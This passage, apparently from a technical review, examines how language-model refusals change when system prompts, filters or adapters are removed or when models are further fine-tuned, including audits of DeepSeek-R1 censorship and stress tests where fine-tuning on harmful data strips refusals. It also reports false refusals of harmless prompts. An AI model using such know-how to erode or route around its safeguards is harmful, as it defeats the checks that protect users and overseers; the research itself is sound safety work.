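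When the system prompt was removed, some refusals became partial instead of disappearing. Partial refusals rose from 1 to 3 in the group about violence in harmless settings, and they also rose in both groups about nonsensical discrimination. A tester who counts only full refusals would therefore overstate how much removing the prompt reduced refusals.

The method of counting refusals matters even more. When human raters counted them, removing the prompt cut Mistral's refusals of unsafe requests by 64 points. The measured drop was 59.5 points using a search for stock refusal phrases and 41 using GPT-4 as a judge. For Llama 2, the same three methods gave drops of 2, 2.5 and 12.5 points, so the estimate of the prompt's effect was about six times as large with GPT-4 as with human raters.

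### When removing a safety prompt increases refusals

Leidinger and Rogers gave seven chat models unfinished questions about 171 social groups, such as "Why are older women", to see whether the models would complete them with stereotypes. Each model answered once with Mistral's default safety prompt and once with no system prompt. None of the models was an adapter trained for the experiment.

They counted refusals in two ways, by searching for stock openings like "I'm sorry" and by using a classifier to detect whether the response was a refusal. Each cell gives the refusal rate with the prompt, then without it.

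| Model | Stock openings | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 98.7% / 71.6% | 51.3% / 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 45.2% / 62.0% | 23.9% / 36.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 26.6% / 40.4% | 19.2% / 32.3% |
| Starling 7B | 24.3% / 7.0% | 14.5% / 15.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 15.6% / 18.3% | 21.1% / 21.5% |
| Sailor 7B | 9.5% / 8.4% | 30.9% / 20.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 0% / 0% | 7.0% / 29.4% |

For Llama 2, the two methods show changes in opposite directions. The stock openings are probably the better guide here, because the responses were at most 20 tokens long and gave the classifier little text to classify. By that measure, most of Llama 2's refusals remained after the prompt was removed, as in XSTest.

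Mistral and Qwen refused more without the safety prompt by both counts. The prompt may have led them to answer kindly where they would otherwise have declined. Kind answers also avoid the stereotype, but they don't count as refusals. On a measure of how favourably a text portrays a group, Mistral scored 42.1 with the prompt and 21.8 without it. Safety prompts can also increase the number of toxic responses. Sailor gave 60 with the prompt and 12 without it.

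So removing the system prompt doesn't always reduce refusals, and the size of any drop is weak evidence about safety unless someone also reads the answers.

### Grok 4's refusal policy

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers a much newer model, but it contains only half of the comparison. The AI company xAI put a refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt, in addition to the model's safety training. The policy tells the model to decline requests that show a clear intent to do serious harm. With its safeguards in place, the model answered 0.00 of the harmful requests in a set of thousands, rounded to two decimal places. When testers added jailbreaks, the rate was at most 0.01. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that take several steps, it was 0.14.

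xAI says that including the policy greatly reduces harmful answers, but the card has no figure for the same requests without it. If the claim is right, Grok 4's learned refusals alone would have let noticeably more through. We can't tell whether that means 5 per cent or 50.

xAI's filters may also contribute to the zero, since they reject some classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons and self-harm. The card does not report their effect separately from the prompt's. According to xAI, the prompt works by having Grok 4 reason explicitly over the policy before deciding whether to refuse. A model that depends on this step would lose the text it reasons from if someone deleted the prompt, whatever it had learned in training.

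### DeepSeek-R1 outside its website

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to run. Running the model privately avoids the filters on DeepSeek's website, so any remaining refusals must come from the weights or from the prompt the user supplies.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied how R1 responds to questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China. They conclude that R1's censorship is part of the released model and persists in private use. DeepSeek released R1 as a complete model, so their finding isn't evidence about adapters.

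They assembled their questions in four steps:

1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, from an archive kept by the media organisation China Digital Times, and used the site's material to define 96 sensitive categories.
2. They searched Reddit and Twitter for questions on these subjects and had GPT-4o write another 1,164.
3. They dropped every question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, which removed requests that most models would decline anyway.
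4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those it censored, about 10,030 in all.

Because of the last step, R1's censorship rate on this set is necessarily 100 per cent. The set is useful for studying what a censored response looks like, but not for estimating how often R1 censors political questions, let alone questions in general.

Few of these responses are refusals in the sense used so far. In 97.3 per cent of them, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it said that Taiwan has always belonged to China. R1 openly declined in only 2.7 per cent of the responses, or about 270, so a test that looked for "I'm sorry" would have missed nearly all of the behaviour.

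For a fairer estimate, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and kept them all, regardless of how R1 responded. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 per cent of questions in 86. The lowest rate, for the Great Leap Forward, was 67 per cent. These rates still apply only to subjects chosen for their sensitivity.

Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. This result also fits the view that the weights are responsible. A filter that reacted to forbidden names and events would probably have blocked these tasks too, whereas a habit learned from direct questions and stock answers could easily fail to extend to them.

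Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern. Run locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, though Naseh and colleagues give no rate for the website and couldn't see whether it used a system prompt, a filter or both. Nearly all the censorship on the website seems to come from the service around the model, and it disappears for anyone who downloads the weights.

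### What DeepSeek-V3 adds

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave a standard pro-China answer to 1,296 of the same 10,030 questions (12.92 per cent) and openly refused 48 (0.48 per cent).

This isn't comparable with R1's 100 per cent because of how the questions were selected. Suppose two identical models each censor a random tenth of 100,000 questions. If we keep only the 10,000 or so that the first model censored, its rate on them is 100 per cent. The second model's rate on the same questions is about 10 per cent, so the selection alone has produced a gap of about 90 points between identical models.

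V3's figure is still informative because V3's responses weren't used to choose the questions. It measures V3 on a list of subjects to which R1 is sensitive. Selection is also unlikely to explain most of the gap, because R1's rates were high on the 2,880 unselected questions. Most likely, V3 already had some of the tendency and R1's later training greatly strengthened it.

V3 ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which may have had its own filters. These might account for some of the 48 refusals, but they are unlikely to have produced the 1,296 statements supporting the Chinese government, so most of what Naseh and colleagues counted must have come from the model or its prompt.

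### Teaching the same habit to another model

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly to pass on R1's reasoning. The smaller models censored 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the 10,030 questions. A model can evidently learn from a censored one without picking up much of the censorship, presumably because few of the samples contained it.

Naseh and colleagues then added the missing examples by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. They tested the model on 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten standard pro-China answers in the training data, it censored its answers to 82 per cent of the questions, and with thirty, 95.5 per cent. When the ten answers all used one fixed refusal instead, the rate was 98.5 per cent.

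This result bears more directly on the question than those for R1 itself, because we know which examples taught the behaviour. Naseh and colleagues describe the method only as supervised fine-tuning, so it may not have involved an adapter. The advantage of the fixed refusal is what we would expect from Labunets's lemma, since identical responses give a training signal that points largely in one direction. As in other studies, the behaviour also spread. The model began to censor questions on other Chinese political subjects and sometimes answered science questions without its usual reasoning.

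### A second audit of DeepSeek-R1

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from the same archive and found far less censorship. Twelve requests, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, R1 mentioned the subject in its reasoning but used none of its key words in the answer. Neither happened with any of 20 neutral subjects.

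Qiu and colleagues tested R1 through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so their results can't confirm what the model's weights do alone. Four of the twelve failures were error messages reading "Content Exists Risk", which came from the service, not the model. The service could have altered other replies less visibly.

The two audits also measured different things. Naseh and colleagues would count a stock answer as censored if it named Taiwan and then repeated the government's position, but the same answer would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword test. One audit asked mostly direct questions and the other asked for comments on a social issue, which may matter for a model that doesn't censor summaries. It is harder to explain why R1 typically skipped its reasoning in the first audit but not in the second. Running the released weights on Qiu and colleagues' 646 requests would show how much of the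 disagreement comes from the hosted service.

### Refusals learned in chat and tested with tools

An adapter can also be used in a different setting from the one in which it learned to refuse. A model trained on plain chat may later run in an agent, a system that lets it call tools such as a web browser. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether refusals carry over to this setting.

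Researchers trained a rank-16 QLoRA adapter for each of seven instruction-tuned models, using 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 ordinary examples. The refusals came from a pool of eight short ones, and none of the examples involved a tool. After merging each adapter into its model, they gave each model the address of a web page and asked it to use the page for one of 296 new harmful tasks. They recorded how often each model called the tool that fetches the page. For comparison, they asked for plain summaries of the same pages.

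| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before | After | Harmless requests with a call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

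In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points, while the models kept using the tool for harmless requests. Training on written refusals alone changed whether the models called the tool, a decision that no training example covered. This is the best evidence here that an adapter's refusals can extend beyond the format in which it learned them. However, all three models still made the call for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

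The other four runs show much less. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. The ordinary examples contained no tool use, so training didn't penalise an adapter for damaging the model's tool use. This is the same weakness as leaving out harmless lookalikes, and adding some ordinary tool calls might fix it. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once with the same settings, so they can't tell whether the models or the training recipe caused these failures.

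Fewer calls don't necessarily mean fewer harmful answers, either. A model can skip the web page and answer from memory, and before any of this training Mistral 7B gave harmful answers this way to 59.5 per cent of the requests. A model can also refuse in writing and still make the call. Across the seven starting models, 33.6 per cent of the harmful calls came with a written refusal, so someone reading only the text would have counted them as successful refusals.

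Nawal and colleagues also tried guardrails on the starting models, with a safety warning in the system prompt and a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls. Together these lowered harmful calls from 57.4 to 43.2 per cent on average across six models. For Hermes, the guardrails lowered the rate by 36 points and the adapter lowered it by 55. But they tested the two separately, so we don't know whether adding an adapter to the guardrails would reduce harmful calls further, or how much of the combined reduction would remain if the guardrails were removed.

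### Prompting or training a model to stay on topic

Companies often want a chatbot to decline harmless but irrelevant requests, such as when someone asks a shopping assistant to write code. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this, including a system prompt, a LoRA adapter and a filter.

The system prompt listed the permitted tasks and instructed the model to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The adapter had rank 16 and was trained on up to 2,048 permitted requests paired with proper answers and 2,048 off-topic ones paired with that same sentence. The filter was a probe, a small classifier that uses the frozen model's activations to determine whether the model may answer.

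The table shows the percentage of requests that Mistral 7B declined with two sets of permitted tasks. Familiar requests resemble the off-topic examples used in training, and unfamiliar ones come from other kinds of task.

| Permitted tasks and method | Permitted requests | Familiar off-topic | Unfamiliar off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks: prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Language tasks: prompt and adapter | 1 | 95 | 28 |
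| Language tasks: prompt and probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |
| Maths and programming: prompt only | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Maths and programming: prompt and adapter | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Maths and programming: prompt and probe | 4 | 100 | 93 |

The adapter was far better than the prompt alone at declining the kinds of off-topic request it had trained on, and it almost never declined a permitted one. Its results on unfamiliar off-topic requests were mixed. When language tasks were permitted, the model declined 28 per cent of these requests after training, compared with 42 per cent before, although both figures varied considerably between tests. The adapter may have learned to recognise particular off-topic tasks and become less responsive to the general rule in the prompt. Yunis and colleagues found that training on more varied off-topic requests helped a great deal.

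These results don't show what the adapter would do without the prompt, because every trained model had the same system prompt in training and testing. When the prompt never varies in the training data, an adapter can learn to decline based on the request alone or on the request and prompt together. Adding a row for the adapter with no prompt would show which it learned here.

We can infer the effect of removing the probe from the prompt-only row, because the probe doesn't change the model's weights. Without it, the share of unfamiliar requests that the system declines would fall from 91 to 42 per cent in one case and from 93 to 28 per cent in the other. A service with such a filter could therefore look very reliable even if the underlying model had learned almost nothing about its limits.

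### A removal test with no training

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026) report in *SafeCtrl-RL* that safer behaviour can partly persist after a safeguard is removed, even though they never trained the language models. Their system scores each response for safety and quality. If the score is too low, the system rewrites the system prompt in one of eleven ways and has the model try again. A separate small program learns which kind of rewrite works best. While the system was running, the average score of four models rose from 0.305 to 0.818.

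Orme and colleagues then removed the safeguard in a pilot test and described the result as partial retention. They think this may reflect more stable patterns of safe response. But the model's weights never changed, so they can't store those patterns. Once the original system prompt is restored, the model's response probabilities for the same message are the same as before the safeguard ran.

Any real improvement must therefore come from something else in the input. If the earlier conversation is still there, the model can imitate its own safe replies. Kim and Kim saw a similar effect when two safety examples in the prompt made an untrained Llama answer fewer safe requests. A new conversation would remove that influence, so there would be no reason to expect the improvement to last.

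The measure of retention is also a poor guide to refusal. The score is

quality⁶ × safety⁴

with both parts between 0 and 1, and a response counts as retained if it scores at least 0.8. A perfectly safe response with a quality of 0.9 scores only 0.53 and would count as a failure. Meanwhile, a response that was already good before the safeguard was added would count as a success. Orme and colleagues also report the change in the average score from before to after, which at least takes the starting point into account, but it still mixes safety with quality.

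## Does a learned refusal last when the weights change again?

Deleting a system prompt or a filter doesn't change the model's weights, but the weights often change again after safety training. A company may fine-tune a chat model on its own documents, add a second adapter or swap one adapter for another. Such changes can remove a refusal that would outlast every runtime guardrail. Some developers remove refusals on purpose, to make a helpful-only model for evaluation, but ordinary further training can also weaken them unintentionally.

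### Detaching an adapter

Detaching an unmerged adapter removes (α/r)BA from each adapted layer and leaves W, so the model goes back to refusing whatever the starting model refused. For example, if the starting model refuses 60 per cent of a set of harmful requests and the adapter raises this to 95 per cent, detaching the adapter returns the rate to 60 per cent.

Detaching an adapter can also increase refusals. Barmina and colleagues' adapted model refused far fewer of the unsafe XSTest requests than its starting model, so detaching that adapter would restore the higher refusal rate.

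Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) use this switch during training in *Learning to Stay Safe*. Their method compares the model in training with its starting model. To avoid keeping a second copy in memory, they run the model over the training data once with the adapter disabled and store the results.

### Merged and stacked adapters

Merging a first adapter produces a new matrix, W₁ = W + s₁B₁A₁, where s₁ is that adapter's α/r. The adapter is then no longer a separate term that can be switched off. Any adapter trained later starts from W₁, so detaching the later adapter leaves the merged refusals in place.

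Whether anyone can undo a second round of training therefore depends on how it was done:

| Second round of training | Weights in use afterwards | What restores the earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same adapter further | W plus the changed adapter | A saved copy of the old adapter |
| Train a new adapter with the first frozen and attached | W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ | Detaching the new adapter |
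| Merge the first adapter, then train a new one | W₁ + s₂B₂A₂ | Detaching the new adapter |
| Merge both adapters | One matrix | A saved copy of W₁, or the second adapter's matrices |

Freezing the first adapter keeps its weights fixed, but training a second adapter can still weaken the refusals it learned. Each layer passes on only the sum of the outputs from the base weights and both adapters, so the second adapter can cancel part of the first one's effect on refusals.

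For example, suppose a starting model's log-odds of refusing some request are −2, a 12 per cent chance. A refusal adapter adds 5, and an adapter later trained on recipes subtracts 3. With both attached, the log-odds are 0 and the model refuses half the time. Detaching only the recipe adapter raises the chance of refusal to 95 per cent. Detaching only the refusal adapter lowers it to less than 1 per cent, below the starting model's 12 per cent.

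Real adapters won't combine this neatly because, although their updates add up within a layer, each layer's output changes what later layers receive. If someone trains two adapters separately and then attaches both, the adapters were never trained to work together. The same problem arises when someone trains a second adapter on top of the first and then detaches the first, because the second was never trained without it. None of the studies here measured refusals in such combinations, so we don't know how large these effects are in practice.

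### What 2,000 maths problems did to refusals

In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) measured how ordinary training affects refusals. They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 2,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that already refuses harmful requests. They repeated this with five random seeds, drawing a new sample of problems each time.

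Before and after training, Heimann and Jacob gave the model 420 harmful prompts from XSTest, AdvBench and JailbreakBench and 350 harmless ones from XSTest and JailbreakBench. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each response was a refusal, because searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals after fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on the model's style.

After ordinary training, the model refused 81.0 per cent of the harmful prompts on average, down from 95.5 per cent, or about 61 fewer refusals. It also refused 7.3 per cent of the harmless prompts, down from 19.8 per cent, which is an improvement. Most of the change looks like a general drop in the tendency to refuse, though refusals fell somewhat more for harmful prompts (1.6 in log-odds) than for harmless ones (1.1).

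The maths data contained no harmful requests, so the training loss didn't penalise the model for losing its refusals. It is less obvious why they would weaken at all. In the earlier formula for refusal scores, a harmless example pushes against refusing only to the extent that the model might refuse it, and the model hardly ever refuses a maths problem. But that formula treats the response as a choice between refusing and complying. Real training also changes which words the model uses to open an answer, and some of that change may carry over to other requests.

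The effect also depends on the model and the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 per cent of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6 per cent after the same training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A developer therefore can't use a test of one model and one dataset to predict how much refusal another combination will lose.

### Changing the weight of each part of an answer

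Heimann and Jacob's method reduces the loss of refusals by changing how much each part of a training response counts. A GSM8K solution consists of a long chain of reasoning and a short final answer, which makes up about 5 per cent of the tokens. Ordinary SFT counts every token equally, so the reasoning gets about 95 per cent of the total weight. The method gives part c of the solution, with n_c tokens, a share of

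n_c^a / Σ n^a

where the sum runs over both parts. Setting a to 1 gives ordinary SFT, and setting it to 0 gives each part half the weight. At −0.5, the final answer gets about 81 per cent.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary SFT (a = 1) | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| Equal weight (a = 0) | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
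| Most weight on the answer (a = −0.5) | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Equal weighting preserved about a third of the refusals of harmful prompts that ordinary training lost, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement appeared with all five seeds. Equal weighting seems mostly to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, including some false refusals. In log-odds, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts is about 4.0 for both ordinary training and equal weighting, compared with 4.5 before training. Heimann and Jacob conclude that the method helps the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the gap widened from 73.7 to 75.5 percentage points. But the gap in percentage points can change even if the model only becomes more reluctant to answer anything.

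The first words of each solution are part of the reasoning, so equal weighting roughly halves their weight. Since a model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses or answers, the method may work partly by training those words less. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of giving the final answer more weight. Heimann and Jacob also don't expect the method to help with data like Alpaca, where the useful content makes up most of each response.

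### Are refusals outliers?

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose that refusals are easy to lose because they differ so much from a model's other responses. They call a set of refusals an outlier mode if the refusals are much less likely than ordinary responses under the original pretrained model and are nearly the same whatever the request.

They measure the first property with perplexity, which for a response of n tokens is

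exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. The second property is easy to see in existing chat models. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For 1,000 safe instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in only about 1 per cent of responses.

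A fixed refusal also behaves in training much like any other fixed sentence. When the researchers paired harmful requests with either a stock refusal or an unrelated sentence, the model learned to reproduce both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on new harmful requests. On one batch of four requests, the gradients were similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for an unrelated string. The gradient for responses written for each request was only 7.3.

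This agrees with Labunets's formula, in which less likely words produce larger gradients. A response to which the model already assigns a high probability needs a smaller change to the weights, so later training may have less to undo. But the responses also differed in length and content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

### How NEST rewrites the responses

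The Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST) method replaces stock refusals with responses that fit the request and resemble the model's usual writing. For supervised fine-tuning, an instruction-tuned model writes these responses from a prompt that tells it to analyse why the request is harmful and respond accordingly. The finished responses for Llama averaged 117 words, and only 0.2 per cent opened with a conventional refusal phrase.

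NEST can also select responses for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The model writes 50 candidates for each request, and two other models score each one for helpfulness (r) and harm (c), where a negative c means safe. NEST picks the safe candidate with the lowest r × c as the preferred response, which tends to exclude short, unhelpful refusals. For example, if two responses both have c = −2, one with r = 4 has a product of −8 and is chosen over one with r = 1, which has a product of −2.

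In the SFT experiments, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, then on 10,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench before and after the second round of fine-tuning.

| Safe responses in training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 / 74.8 | 23.9 / 86.5 | 41.9 / 79.8 |
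| An instruction-tuned model's usual responses | 46.5 / 63.8 | 18.3 / 73.2 | 37.7 / 68.7 |
| NEST | 28.8 / 58.7 | 10.5 / 70.1 | 35.1 / 60.6 |

Models trained with NEST gave the fewest harmful responses both before and after the further training. NEST limited the increase most clearly on Llama, where harmful responses rose by 26 points, compared with 38 with stock refusals. On Mistral, they rose by 60 points with NEST and 63 with stock refusals, and on Qwen by 30 and 26. For Mistral and Qwen, much of NEST's final advantage comes from starting out safer. After the further training, every version gave harmful responses to more than half of the prompts.

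A smaller experiment is more relevant to adapters. The researchers took two LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B, one trained on stock refusals and the other with NEST, and trained each further on GSM8K maths problems. Out of 520 AdvBench requests, the stock-refusal adapter refused 315 before the maths training and 84 after it, while the NEST adapter went from 352 to 178. NEST therefore started with more refusals and lost fewer. Before the maths training, both adapters refused about 9 to 10 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, so NEST's advantage didn't come from refusing more of everything.

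Both adapters lost far more of their refusal behaviour than Heimann and Jacob's chat model did after further training on the same kind of problem. The models' earlier training may explain much of the difference. A chat model has usually had extensive safety training, whereas these adapters had learned to refuse from 1,000 examples. The adapters were also trained on about eleven times as many maths examples in the further training.

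### Does perplexity predict what lasts?

Zhang and colleagues found that models with lower-perplexity responses tended to lose less safety. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 across all of them. Lowering perplexity below about 3 didn't bring proportional gains.

In their most direct test, they kept the same candidate responses and changed only how they chose among the safe ones for DPO. After further training, 58.6 per cent of the model's responses were harmful when they had chosen the lowest-perplexity candidates, and 65.8 per cent when they had chosen the highest. This supports the outlier account, although the effect is modest. NEST's own selection rule resulted in 60.8 per cent, practically the same as choosing a safe candidate at random (61.0 per cent).

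Using fewer ordinary examples alongside the same 1,000 NEST examples in the first stage of training helped the models keep more of their safety later, but gradually made their ordinary answers worse.

### Drift in the model's representations

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) look for the cause of weakened refusals in the later training rather than in the refusals' wording. They represent refusal as a small set of directions in the model's activations, extracted before any further training. As refusals weakened in their experiments, harmful requests activated these directions less strongly. The directions also moved, and more of each training update fell along them.

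Their method keeps the original weights frozen and trains small edits to the model's activations. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the edit's refusal part)²

The refusal part is the component of the edit that lies along the original refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an edit moves the activation by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 in some other direction. The penalty is then λ × 3² = 9λ, and the movement of 4 adds nothing to it. The model can still learn a new task if it can do so mostly in other directions.

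Asif and Amiri's main experiment was a stress test with a few harmful examples, so its figures don't measure how much refusals ordinarily erode. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5 per cent of AdvBench attacks with plain LoRA and 0.9 per cent with RefusalGuard. The protected model was less accurate on GSM8K, at 67 per cent compared with 76. Limiting movement in the directions RefusalGuard protects can therefore preserve refusals, but the comparison with LoRA doesn't show whether protecting other directions would have worked as well.

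### Adjusting the penalty to the risk

Goel and colleagues instead keep the model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model, and they do so more strongly when the training data looks dangerous. Their loss is

(1 − β) × (SFT loss) + β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

A separate scorer rates the risk of each batch from 0 to 1. It can be a small classifier that uses activations from before the model responds, or another language model that scores the responses. The weight β rises with the risk score from 0.1 to 0.9, so the two terms have equal weight when the score is 0.5.

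The main result also comes from training on harmful data. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 0.3 per cent of the test prompts before training, 96.9 per cent after ordinary SFT and 3.7 per cent after training with the adaptive penalty. A simpler method, with fixed limits that are strictest for the first few tokens, had a similar rate of 4.3 per cent. The difference was larger on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the rate was 5.7 per cent with the adaptive penalty and 13.7 per cent with the simpler method.

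These results may not carry over to ordinary data. A set of maths problems should get risk scores near zero, so β would stay near 0.1 and the method would amount to a weak fixed penalty. That penalty also compares the two models only on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly measure whether their responses to harmful requests still match.

### Where the explanations disagree

Some of the explanations are compatible. Uniform refusals depend on few directions, which lets a rank-1 adapter learn them and may also make them easy to overwrite. If so, a penalty on those directions could protect the refusals. A developer could use NEST when first teaching the refusals and RefusalGuard during later training.

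Researchers disagree about whether the damage from later training is specific to safety. Asif and Amiri argue that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain it, because later training disrupts the particular structures behind refusal. Zhang and colleagues argue that any narrow, formulaic response is vulnerable, so a fixed sentence unrelated to safety should be just as fragile as a refusal. Their experiments show that models learn both kinds of response in similar ways, which is weaker evidence than showing that models forget them in similar ways.

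Goel and colleagues' method assumes that a scorer can identify the batches most likely to damage safety. That makes sense for harmful examples, but Heimann and Jacob's model lost refusals after training on maths problems with nothing in them for a scorer to flag. With data like that, the risk may come from how training changes the model as a whole, which scoring one batch at a time could miss.

The outlier account also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals were more uniform than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, so we would expect Llama's to be more fragile. Yet in Heimann and Jacob's tests of smaller models from related families, Llama refused nearly all harmful prompts after the maths training, while Qwen lost many of its refusals. The models differ in size and version, so this doesn't refute the account. But the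 same Llama model refused only half of the harmful prompts after training on Alpaca, so whether its refusals last must depend on more than their form.

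## What differs between a guarded and an unguarded variant of a model?

"Unguarded" can describe three kinds of model that refuse different things. The developer may have switched off some filters, left out a safety prompt, or trained new weights to comply.

| What makes it "unguarded" | Weights | Refusals that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer filters | Same | Learned refusals, and any that a system prompt still calls for |
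| No safety prompt | Same | Learned refusals that training didn't tie to the prompt, and any filter blocks |
| Training to comply | Different | Whatever the new training failed to remove, and any filter blocks |

DeepSeek-R1 is unguarded on a private computer because it runs without the website's filters, and Llama 2 is unguarded when it runs without its system prompt. Both keep all the refusal behavior they learned in training, which a developer tries to remove when making a helpful-only model. Results from one kind of unguarded model are therefore weak evidence about another.

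### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same underlying weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software.

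The extra safeguards are classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), and work that could speed up frontier AI development. They add to an older classifier against chemical and biological weapons that all of Anthropic's recent frontier models have.

In most of Anthropic's tests, "Mythos 5" means the model with its deployment safeguards off. For partners, it means the model with the "relevant" safeguards lifted, so a partner with access for security work may still run into a biology filter. A test result for Mythos 5 therefore may not describe the model a given partner gets.

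The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter then uses the verdicts of both the probe and the second model to decide whether to block the conversation.

What the user sees after a block depends on how they reach the model:

- In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at release.
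- In the Messages API, the interface for developers, the request fails by default and the response gives a category of reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead.
- Some other interfaces always switch to Opus and record the switch as a separate event.

A tester could send the same request to the same weights through the same filter and get an answer in one place and a refusal in another.

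The filters can also change faster than the model. Two days after the release, Anthropic updated its description of the safeguard on frontier AI development because the safeguard had been changed to switch to an Opus model. A result for Fable 5 therefore needs a date as well as a model name.

Anthropic kept the two-configuration arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* summarizes the difference as classifiers added to Fable. The underlying model is new, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ in both weights and filters, and comparing them would not isolate the effect of either.

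### What the model refuses without the extra filters

Anthropic tested both June configurations on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active. The middle column shows the percentage of harmful requests where the response didn't help with the harm, including safe redirections as well as refusals.

| Configuration | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
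|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no system prompt | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, system prompt from the claude.ai app | 98.51% | 0.49% |

With no system prompt, the two configurations score within each other's margin of error, presumably because most of the 16 areas lie outside the four subjects the extra filters cover. Switching to Opus 4.8 would barely change the scores anyway, since Opus scored 97.46 per cent on the same harmful requests.

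The system prompt had a larger effect. It cut the share of harmful requests that got harmful help from 3.06 to 1.49 per cent, and raised refusals of harmless requests from almost none to about one in 200. On these tests, using Fable 5 without the app's prompt would change its behaviour more than switching to Mythos 5.

The prompt mattered most in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58 per cent of these conversations without the prompt (with a margin of error of 14 points) and in 96 per cent with it. An appropriate response is usually a supportive answer, not a refusal, so these figures show how much the model's safe behaviour depends on the prompt but not how often it refuses.

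Drug advice is a clearer case of a refusal that depends on the prompt. The model tended to give specific guidance on using illegal drugs when the user framed the request as harm reduction. Before the release, Anthropic changed the default prompt to tell the model to decline details such as doses and combinations, which greatly improved its responses in the app. Anthropic says it still wants to train the distinction into future models, so a developer who uses the same weights without the prompt should expect fewer of these refusals.

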